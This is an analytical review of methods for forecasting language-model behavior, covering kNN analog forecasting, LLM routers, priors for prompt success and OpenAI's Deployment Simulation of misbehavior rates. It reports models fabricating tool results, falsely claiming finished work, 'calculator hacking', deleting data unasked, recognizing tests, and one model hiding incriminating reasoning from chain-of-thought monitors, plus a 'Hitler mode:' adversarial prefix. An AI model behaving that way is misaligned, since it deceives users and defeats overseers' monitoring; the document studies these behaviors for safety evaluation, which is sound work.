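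Ho therefore repeated the test without the closest matches. For a statement that risk makes life more exciting and that people should live on the edge, the neighbors left under a similarity cap of 0.9 included "Taking risks makes life fun and interesting". Those left under a cap of 0.8 included "Risks are worth taking". The 0.9 cap lowered correlations that had been above 0.85 by about 0.02, and those that had been below 0.7 by about 0.10. The 0.8 cap lowered correlations by about 0.20. Even then, for every model but one, the neighbors predicted the model's responses better than other models' answers to the same question did.

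Beating the other models is an achievement because their answers are one of the harder baselines, but these models disagreed substantially. The most similar pair, two sizes of flan-t5, had a correlation of 0.76, and GPT-3.5-era models correlated only weakly with the rest.

Ho also reports correlations rather than skill over a baseline. Each set mixes statements that fit the trait with statements that go against it, so a forecaster who sorted the statements into "for risk" and "against risk" and predicted the model's average response to each group might have achieved a high correlation too. The study doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how much the individual neighbors added.

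Ho then added "Hitler mode:" to the start of every question, to imitate a user trying to bring out bad behavior. Most models' answers changed substantially on several traits, and forecasts based on the original questions became poor. On agreeableness, some correlations turned negative, so the forecasts pointed the wrong way. The old answers still predicted the new ones fairly well where the prefix had little effect, such as on questions about whether the model would resist changes to its goals.

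The forecasts recovered once the archive included answers to other questions with the same prefix. For this test, Ho measured similarity using numbers from the model's own input layer instead of a separate embedding. Since every question shared the prefix, any difference in similarity had to come from the statements.

So the archive must include cases that already contain the feature that changes the behavior. This is easy to arrange for a known prefix but much harder for one that users haven't invented yet.

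### Choosing between models by their record

Routers provide a harder test of analog forecasting, which has to compete there with predictors trained for the same job. A kNN router is an analog forecaster that finds the k past queries most similar to the new one. For each available model, it averages the model's scores on those queries and subtracts a penalty for the average cost. It then picks the model with the highest result.

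In May 2025 Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared this router with a range of trained ones. The text tests used published results from four collections of questions, covering mathematics, knowledge, code and following instructions. The image tests used five sets of questions about pictures. Among the rivals were

- linear regression, which gives each number in the embedding a fixed weight,
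- a small neural network,
- a graph network, which passes information between linked queries and models, and
- an attention network, which gets the same neighbors as kNN and learns how much weight to give each.

Li gave each router a single score out of 100 that combines the quality it achieved at every level of spending. In the table, "random" means choosing a model at random, and "perfect" means always choosing the best model for the query. For the last two columns, Li used six datasets, training the routers on one and testing them either on new questions from it or on the others.

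| Router | Text | Images | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.4 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| kNN, 10 neighbors | 49.2 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| kNN, 100 neighbors | 52.7 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
| Linear regression | 53.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Small neural network | 51.7 | 68.1 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| Graph network, 100 neighbors | 51.8 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 72.4 |
| Attention network, 100 neighbors | 50.2 | 71.5 | 76.7 | 72.2 |
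| Perfect | 64.9 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

On text, kNN with 100 neighbors closed half the gap between random and perfect choice and beat the graph and attention networks. On images, it had the best average of all the methods. It was also about 13 times faster than either network, and an archive of ten million queries would take up only 30 gigabytes of memory.

However, linear regression and two other methods that Li tested did slightly better than kNN on text. Hamill and Whitaker also found a small difference with rain, where logistic regression did almost as well as their analogs. Li's results therefore suggest that a forecaster loses little by using kNN, but they don't show that looking up similar cases is better than fitting a simple formula to the whole archive.

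These forecasts also may not have been very local. Li's archive for AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, held 563 queries, so 100 neighbors made up nearly a fifth of it. An average over that much of the archive can't reflect much about the particular query.

How a router uses its neighbors also matters. In another version of the test, each neighbor voted for the model that had done best on it, and the router chose the winner. kNN came last, with an average of 39 to 40 against 42 to 43 for the others. Li considers this version a poor guide because it doesn't show how much each router spends. But voting also discards how much better the winning model was, which averaging the neighbors' scores preserves.

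Later studies broadly support the view that elaborate routers gain little. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten methods on more than 400,000 results and found that most perform similarly under the same conditions. *The Routing Plateau* ranks kNN among the leading methods on every test, though they all stop improving at about the same level.

### Robust, or just average?

Li found that, of the routers tested, kNN with 100 neighbors had the smallest drop in performance when queries came from an unfamiliar dataset. It lost 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for linear regression and 6.7 for the router with the largest drop. Li suggests that kNN adapts by using the most relevant past cases.

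A less flattering explanation is that, when nothing in the archive is close to the new query, the router picks whichever model does well in general, because the average of 100 distant cases will be near the average of the whole archive. That choice is sensible but needs no information about the query. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the router with always using the best single model, and Li's tables compare it only with random and perfect choice.

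Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. They used RouterBench (34,771 prompts) and SPROUT (43,887 prompts), each of which combines several well-known tests. They removed one test at a time from the archive and routed its questions using the rest. They scored each router by the average correctness of the chosen models minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

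With an ordinary embedding, kNN scored 0.6615 on RouterBench, compared with 0.6618 for always using the best single model. On SPROUT, kNN scored 0.7529 and the best single model scored 0.7575. By the previous section's standard, the analog forecasts had no skill on unfamiliar tests.

The method went wrong in its choice of neighbors. When a query's own test was in the archive, about 95 percent or more of its 100 nearest neighbors came from that test. When it wasn't, most came from one other test with a similar topic or layout, and that test was rarely the best predictor of how the models would compare.

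### The argument from locality

Li also offers a theoretical reason to expect kNN to do well. Its premise is a precise version of the idea that behavior is regular. Let u(x, m) be the usefulness of model m on query x, meaning its score minus the cost penalty. Performance is local if, for any two queries x₁ and x₂ less than δ apart,

|u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

where ε(δ) falls to zero as δ does. Queries that lie close together must get similar results from each model.

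The proof divides the space of queries into small regions, each about δ across. In d dimensions there are about C/δ^d of them, where C depends on the shape of the space. If every region holds at least k archived queries, every new query has k neighbors within δ. Their average is then within ε(δ) of the truth, and the router can lose at most 2ε(δ) by choosing the wrong model. To fill the regions with probability 1 − α, the archive needs a number of queries proportional to

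(C / δ^d) × log(1/α)

This same growth with dimension makes good weather analogs rare. Li then argues that a trained network with L layers needs at least about L/ε(δ)² queries to do equally well. Li concludes that kNN can learn from fewer examples when d is low and ε(δ) shrinks quickly.

The proof relies on several assumptions. New queries must come from the same distribution as the archive, so the proof does not support the results on unfamiliar datasets. No region of the query space can be too rare. The archive must record a model's true usefulness on each query, although in practice it often holds a single result that partly reflects chance. Locality must hold for every pair of close queries, which rules out sharp boundaries such as the one between opening one's own garage and opening a neighbor's.

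Even if all of this holds, kNN compares poorly when we put numbers into the two formulas. If usefulness changes in proportion to distance, so that ε(δ) = δ, and the target accuracy is 0.1, then, leaving out constants, kNN needs 10^d queries in d dimensions and a three-layer network needs at least 300. In two dimensions kNN needs only 100 queries, fewer than the network, but it needs 1,000 in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Li estimates that the RouterBench embeddings have between 2 and 28 dimensions and the image embeddings between 13 and 18, so the formulas favor kNN in few of the cases where it did well.

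The figure for the network is a minimum, and Li's proof drops a factor from it that grows with d. Restoring that factor raises the network's requirement in ten dimensions to about 17 million queries, still far below 10 billion.

Li would answer that ε(δ) may shrink faster than δ, but there is a limit to how fast it can shrink. Suppose that ε(δ) = δ², and that two queries at distance 1 are connected by a chain of other possible queries. If the chain has ten steps of 0.1, usefulness changes by less than 0.01 at each step and so by less than 0.1 overall. With a thousand equal steps, the total change is less than 0.001. Since the steps can be as small as we like, usefulness can't change at all between the two queries.

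This problem doesn't arise if queries form separate clusters with empty space between them, because no such chain exists. Such clustering is quite plausible, since questions from the same test do cluster together. But then the forecaster mainly needs to know which cluster a query belongs to, and could use the cluster's average without looking up any individual cases.

Li also supports the premise with data. In two sets of questions, pairs that were further apart showed less agreement in which models did well, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 between distance and agreement. But Li grouped the pairs by distance before computing these correlations, which averages away the differences between individual pairs and makes the trend look much tighter than it would be for a single new query and its neighbor.

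The theorem therefore doesn't explain why kNN works as well as it does. A better explanation may be that a model's performance depends on far fewer features than the embedding records. If so, a forecaster should look for a measure of similarity that is based on those features.

### Better measures of similarity

Torti and colleagues tried this by changing only the embedding. They ran each prompt partway through the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the model's internal values at that point as the prompt's embedding. They used Qwen only for this step, and it was not among the models being compared. They reasoned that a model trained to respond to instructions would represent what a prompt asks for, whereas an ordinary embedding mostly represents the prompt's topic.

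With this change, kNN's score on unfamiliar tests rose from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on RouterBench and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 on SPROUT. It now clearly beat the best single model on both. The squared error in predicting how well each model would do fell by 14 percent on RouterBench and 22 percent on SPROUT.

Much of the difference came from answer format, a feature that anyone could have listed in advance but that the old embedding, a general measure of meaning, often missed. With the new embedding, nearly all of a query's neighbors on RouterBench had the same answer format as the query, either multiple choice or free text, compared with only 76 percent with the old one. When Torti and colleagues kept the old embedding but allowed only neighbors with the right format, they recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement on RouterBench, though only about a quarter on SPROUT.

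When cost didn't count, however, none of the routers beat the best single model on unfamiliar tests. On RouterBench, most of kNN's gain came from better predictions of what each answer would cost. It is harder to predict when the best model will fail and a generally weaker one will succeed, and the new embedding did not solve that problem.

*VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) compares queries by what makes them difficult. A language model first writes a short analysis of a query's difficulty, covering seven abilities such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. The router then looks for past queries with similar analyses. Wording can be a poor guide to difficulty. Two requests to build a website may use almost the same words even though one is for a simple personal page and the other needs careful planning, while two arithmetic problems that each take a single step may share no words.

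On one set of human comparisons between two models' answers, this router predicted the preferred answer 60 percent of the time when a small model wrote the analyses. A kNN router that compared the text of queries was right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Tang and colleagues took that kNN router from an existing software package, so the two routers may differ in more than their measure of similarity. Their method is also somewhat less simple than the original view, because someone has to decide which seven abilities matter.

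Another option is to let a language model read the similar cases and judge which are relevant. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) gave one model a question, another model's answer, and the five most similar past cases, with each past answer marked right or wrong. The first model then estimated the chance that the new answer was correct. When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers, the cases raised its accuracy from 80.7 to 83.3 percent. They barely helped the smaller Qwen3-8B, and made it less accurate when it judged a different model.

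The reader already had the answer, so this isn't quite a forecast. It was also compared with a reader that had no past cases, so some of the gain may come from learning how often the other model is right in general. But given the five garage prompts, a capable reader could give less weight to the closest one because it concerns the user's own door, which an average can't do.

### What three passed tests are worth

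A person who has just written a prompt usually wants to predict how often the model will be right. For example, if the prompt tells a model to pick out valid phone numbers and the model gets the first three right, the person wants to know how often it will be right next month.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, study this question and use similar past cases to answer it. They treat each test as a coin toss that comes up "pass" with an unknown probability θ. After a passes and b failures, Bayes' rule gives

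P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × θ^a × (1 − θ)^b

The last two factors depend only on the tests. The first, P(θ), is the prior, which describes how common each success rate was among programs in general before anyone ran a test.

Zheng and colleagues had language models write 700 ordinary programs, including Python scripts and patterns for matching text, and 700 prompts for the same 70 tasks. They ran each program and prompt about 100 times. Most of the ordinary programs either always worked or never did. The prompts had a wide range of success rates, and many almost always worked, but not every time.

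A simplified example shows why this matters. The shares before the tests are invented, but they follow the same pattern.

| True success rate | Ordinary programs, before | After three passes | Prompts, before | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 93% | 10% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 4% |
| 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

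Requiring three passes in a row eliminates the ordinary programs that never work. Nearly all the remaining programs are perfect, and their average success rate is 99 percent. The same test eliminates very few flawed prompts, because a prompt that works 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of passing three times in a row. The remaining prompts have an average success rate of 85 percent, and fewer than one in four is perfect.

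Since the prior makes so much difference, Zheng and colleagues try to build a better one for each prompt. Their method, RAP (retrieved approximate prior), starts with a few example tasks of the kind the prompt will be used for. It finds about 100 similar tasks in an archive, then picks the five archived prompts that succeeded and failed on the same tasks as the new prompt. Those prompts' success rates become the prior.

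The calculation uses the Beta distribution, which describes an unknown success rate with two numbers, α and β. One can think of them as imaginary passes and failures. The expected success rate is α / (α + β), and the update consists of addition: after a real passes and b real failures, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + a, β + b), with an expected success rate of

(α + a) / (α + β + a + b)

A forecaster with no archive can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. After three passes and no failures, the estimate is 4/5, or 80 percent. If similar prompts solved 60 percent of similar tasks, RAP counts this as at most 40 imaginary tests, so the prior is about Beta(24, 16) and three passes give 27/43, or 63 percent. If the similar prompts had solved 95 percent, the prior would be about Beta(38, 2) and the same three passes would give 95 percent.

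The archive's influence fades as real results come in. If the prompt passes 180 of 200 tests, the forecaster who started at 60 percent will estimate 85 percent, and the one with no archive will estimate 90.

RAP computes a separate Beta distribution for each of the five similar prompts and averages them equally. It weakens the distributions that fit the new prompt's results badly, but still gives each a fifth of the weight. An exact application of Bayes' rule would also give more weight to the prompts that made the observed results most likely. Suppose that four of the five prompts solved 60 percent of the tasks and one solved 95 percent. After the new prompt passes its first three tasks, RAP's estimate is 69 percent, while the exact estimate is nearly 80 percent.

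Zheng and colleagues tested RAP on 60 prompts in ten areas, including law, physics, coding and simulated household chores. They measured each prompt's true success rate on 200 further tasks and compared RAP with a forecaster who had no archive and one who used the whole archive as the prior. RAP had the smallest error on average, whether or not the archive included tasks from the same area. They show these gains as curves but don't give numbers for them. Having tasks from the same area helped most when the forecaster had seen only a few results, as one would expect from the formula. A larger archive also helped.

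This is the best evidence here for using similar cases in particular, because RAP beat the average of the whole archive and not just a forecaster with no information. However, RAP has to run the new prompt on the archived tasks to find prompts that behave like it. A forecaster who has done that could use the new prompt's own success rate on those tasks, and Zheng and colleagues don't test this simpler method.

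RAP also helped less with stronger models. Prompts tended more toward always succeeding or always failing on GPT-5-mini than on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so a few tests gave the forecaster more information and the archive added less. If that trend continues, similar past cases will be most useful for tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

### Distance as a warning

An analog forecaster can detect when a new input is unlike anything in the archive. When Ho added the "Hitler mode:" prefix, the average similarity of the nearest neighbor fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7. This drop was visible without running the model, even though the archive contained no adversarial prompts. Li recommends a similar check for routers, distrusting the forecast when the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor is unusually large. Li also suggests distrusting a forecast when the neighbors disagree, as van den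 Dool did with the weather.

No single similarity threshold works for every embedding. Among the embeddings Ho tried, the average similarity between a statement and its nearest neighbor ranged from about 0.85 to 0.97, so a similarity of 0.85 would be typical with one embedding and unusually low with another. A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring how similar each archived prompt is to its nearest neighbor in the archive, then flagging new prompts that are more isolated than, say, 99 percent of the archived ones.

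The warning is based on the wording of the input, and wording and behavior don't always change together. The prefix made every question look unfamiliar, which was a false alarm for questions about changes to the model's goals, where the old answers still held. Missed alarms are more serious. The closest prompt in the garage example has a similarity of 0.91, so there is no warning that a change of owner might turn an answer into a refusal. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with whole subjects. Chemistry and engineering questions are worded alike, but prompts have quite different patterns of success on them.

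A forecaster can build the warning into the forecast by treating the base rate as a prior. If b is the base rate and m is the number of cases it counts for, the forecast becomes

p = (m × b + w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ) / (m + w₁ + … + wₖ)

Suppose that the model refuses 5 percent of all prompts, that the forecast gives this base rate the same weight as five cases, and that two of the five neighbors were refusals. If the neighbors are close and each has a weight of 1, the forecast is 22.5 percent. If they are distant and each has a weight of 0.1, it is about 8 percent, not far from the base rate. This works only if the weights depend on the actual distance. The weights that Platzer and colleagues used would not work, because they depend on each neighbor's distance relative to the median among the chosen neighbors and so stay about the same when all the neighbors are far away.

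Returning to the base rate is only safe if the base rate still holds. In Ho's test it often didn't, because the prefix changed the overall rate at which many of the models agreed with the statements. A forecaster could have taken the drop in similarity as a sign to stop trusting the old answers, but would have had to ask the models some questions with the prefix to learn the new rate.

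## The case for rerunning past inputs on the new model

When a developer replaces a model, the recorded answers in an archive go out of date, but the prompts are still a sample of what people ask. A forecaster can therefore discard the old answers, send the old prompts to the new model, and count how often each behavior occurs.

In ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made false claims about its tools, such as inventing a search result, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Someone relying on that record would have predicted about the same rate for the next model, GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues instead replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4 and predicted 198 per 100,000, close to the actual rate of 207.

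Their method, Deployment Simulation, is the most thoroughly tested version of this approach, but its results are more mixed than this example suggests.

### How Deployment Simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. From recent conversations with the old model, the researchers pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a prefix, and delete everything after it.
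2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setup that copies the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, which is another model that decides whether a reply belongs in a given category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
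5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers freeze the grader first because changing it between steps 4 and 5 could raise or lower a rate even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so any earlier replies in the prefix are still the old model's. Suppose a user asked how to open a garage door, got an answer, and then asked about the neighbor's door. The new model might have answered the first question differently, and the user might then never have asked the second. Williams and colleagues accept this approximation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

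The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of how people use these models.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment, extremist content or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers committed to their forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4.

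### Three hypotheses

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates. (This is the persistence forecast.)
- It would forecast more accurately than OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts.
- No new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind, though not made before the release.

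The third hypothesis held up, as the audit of real conversations found nothing new. A behavior at the threshold rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that occurs ten times or more, which is a strong assumption about an automated search.

On the second hypothesis, the simulation did better than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly. The researchers made the test-based forecasts by fitting a line for each category relating three earlier models' test scores to their real failure rates. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation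 was more accurate in six of the nine categories that have such a test (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the test-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was also better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rates in these nine categories changed 13 times by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right 12 times, and Challenging Prompts did so 7 times. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests could not predict a change.

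The first hypothesis failed. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers tested whether chance could explain this average by taking the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and trying every combination of plus and minus signs on the 20 differences, about a million in all. If neither method is better, every combination is equally likely. About 66 percent of the combinations favored the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so p = 0.66.

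The forecasts of 20 April had given p = 0.20. The difference comes from a single transcription error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure made the persistence forecast look much worse than it was.

### Why the old rates were so hard to beat

The simulation's forecast rates nevertheless correlate strongly with the actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release.

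Some failures are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who knows only that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates run from 2 to 322 per 100,000. The previous model's rates already contain this information about which failures are common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the actual rates, calculated from the published rates, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Half of the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate, and so were half of the previous model's rates.

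The two methods made their errors in different places, as these eight categories show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
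| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False claims to have done the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in the first four rows, where the rate changed substantially, but less accurate in the next three, where it changed little. The exception is calculator hacking, where the rate changed substantially but the simulation's prediction was far off.

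Common failures dominate the score the researchers used for their test. The simulation was off by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts and 3.5 on extremist content, but the error on fabricated facts counts about 40 times as much because they are 70 times as common. The simulation did worse than persistence on fabricated facts and better on false claims about tools, and these two differences almost exactly cancel. Most of its remaining disadvantage comes from calculator hacking. A test that depends so heavily on three categories could easily miss a real advantage of the simulation.

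Williams and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

Persistence forecasts of the weather likewise do well in settled weather and fail when a front arrives. But persistence is easier to beat on days chosen afterwards because they were stormy. Similarly, the old rates were by definition wrong by a factor of about 1.5 or more in those 11 categories, and a developer deciding on a release doesn't yet know which categories those will be.

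The developer does know where the simulation predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and the forecast was closer to it than the old rate was in only four. The simulation wrongly predicted large drops in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. So in this version, a predicted change was a reason to investigate a category, but a predicted drop was not yet a reason to worry less about it.

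Part of the trouble was a constant bias, which a forecaster can reduce. The simulation put harassment by GPT-5.4 at 36.5 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's actual 56.0. But it also put GPT-5.2 itself at only 37.6, so it really predicted almost no change between the models. Multiplying the old actual rate by the simulated change gives

56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

which is much closer to the actual 63.4. For the nine categories where the paper gives all the numbers, this correction reduces the average error (a geometric mean) from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the old rates alone. Nine categories are too few to settle the matter. But Hamill and Whitaker's rain forecasts improved for a similar reason, when they used the record to correct a weather model's habitual errors.

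### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is a small deception in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the prediction used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it was based on about three cases. Sampling error can't explain the miss, though, because the actual rate would have produced about 70 cases.

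To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

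The first factor on the right is the prefix error, which arises because people were asking different things by the time the new model was released. The second is the environment error, which compares the same model on conversations from the same source, so any gap beyond chance must come from differences between the simulation and the real product. The two errors can cancel, for instance if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

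Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for running the model differed from what ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since fixed this.

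This split also helps explain why persistence did so well. The old rates come from the previous model, but OpenAI measured them in the real product, so they contain no environment error. The simulation runs the new model, but in an imperfect copy of the product. It gives the better forecast only if the change in the model affects the rates more than the flaws in the copy do.

The prefix error was smaller than one might expect, given that people keep finding new uses for these models. Fresher conversations might have reduced it further, since the GPT-5.2 prefixes came from December and January, at least 40 days before the period in March on which the researchers scored the forecasts. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model,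 may explain some of this.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of a behavior that rerunning past inputs can reveal and looking up old answers can't. GPT-5 had not done it, so averaging over its replies to even the most similar past inputs would have given a predicted rate of about zero. Williams and colleagues found that their audit, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have discovered the behavior before release. However, they ran the audit after the release, and the behavior was fairly common, so the result is only limited evidence that an audit would find the next such behavior.

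### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and a forecast based on that test will then underestimate how often it misbehaves. Prompts written by testers often look like tests. Replayed conversations come from real users, so the model should find it harder to recognize them as tests.

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before replying) for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). Third, they searched the chain of thought for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the reply.

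| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the replays are close to real use and far from the traditional tests, which the model mostly recognized by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations, at least for chat. The advantage matters less for analog forecasts from stored answers, because a model that wrote those answers in real use was not being tested.

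These figures come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own chats, where a copied environment needs to supply little beyond text. Agents are harder to fool.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, and a single task can involve hundreds of such steps. Replaying a task faithfully would require restoring every file and outside service to its earlier state, which is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be worse, since it could do the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

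Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible result. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that the same command can get the same result, including any error message,
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands,
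- a database of past commands and their results from other tasks, and
- read-only access to network services.

Predicting a new command's result from past commands is a form of analog forecasting, applied to the tools instead of the model. The original record helps less if the new model acts very differently from the old one.

To test the simulator, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and the simulated ending of a task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent when it had all four. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would score 50 percent. A better judge might still be able to tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other.

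A more direct test is whether the replays reproduce known rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misbehavior matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

### Later use in system cards

OpenAI has since used the method for several releases and reported the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Every result so far is for OpenAI's own models and relies on graders OpenAI chose.

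In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases". For example, the simulation predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI thought it might have misled the grader by removing personal details from the conversations.

By July OpenAI had changed how it makes the comparison. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and reported the difference. As in the harassment example above, this removes any bias that affects both simulations equally. OpenAI also compared the simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and other misconduct. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content but not all of those for misconduct.

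The July forecasts for chat mostly showed modest changes. For example, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and misrepresentation of completed work would fall by about 30 percent. The company tested each category at the 10 percent level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the reported changes may be due to chance. It also found no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this is less reassuring because the simulation of GPT-5.4 had missed most of that behavior.

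OpenAI could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only one of these releases for which OpenAI has scored blind forecasts category by category.

Simulation has had one partial success with coding agents. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5. Serious misbehavior means actions a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model.

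To forecast the next model's behavior, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks through both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, September 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The simulation could still be misleading. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. The near-perfect match that GPT-5.2 showed in chat did not carry over to these tasks. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the simulation will understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

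OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But the check misses suspicions that the model never writes down, and according to the same card, Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

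### What rerunning costs

Looking up stored answers takes almost no computation, because the developer already has the answers and can find the nearest neighbors in a fraction of a second. Using the previous model's rates takes even less.

In a replay, the developer generates a new reply for every conversation and then grades it. With 200,000 conversations and 20 categories, one grader call per category for each reply would come to 4 million calls, so grading could easily cost more than generating the replies. The developer has to pay for both again with each new model. Analog forecasting also needs graded outcomes, but each stored answer has to be graded only once.

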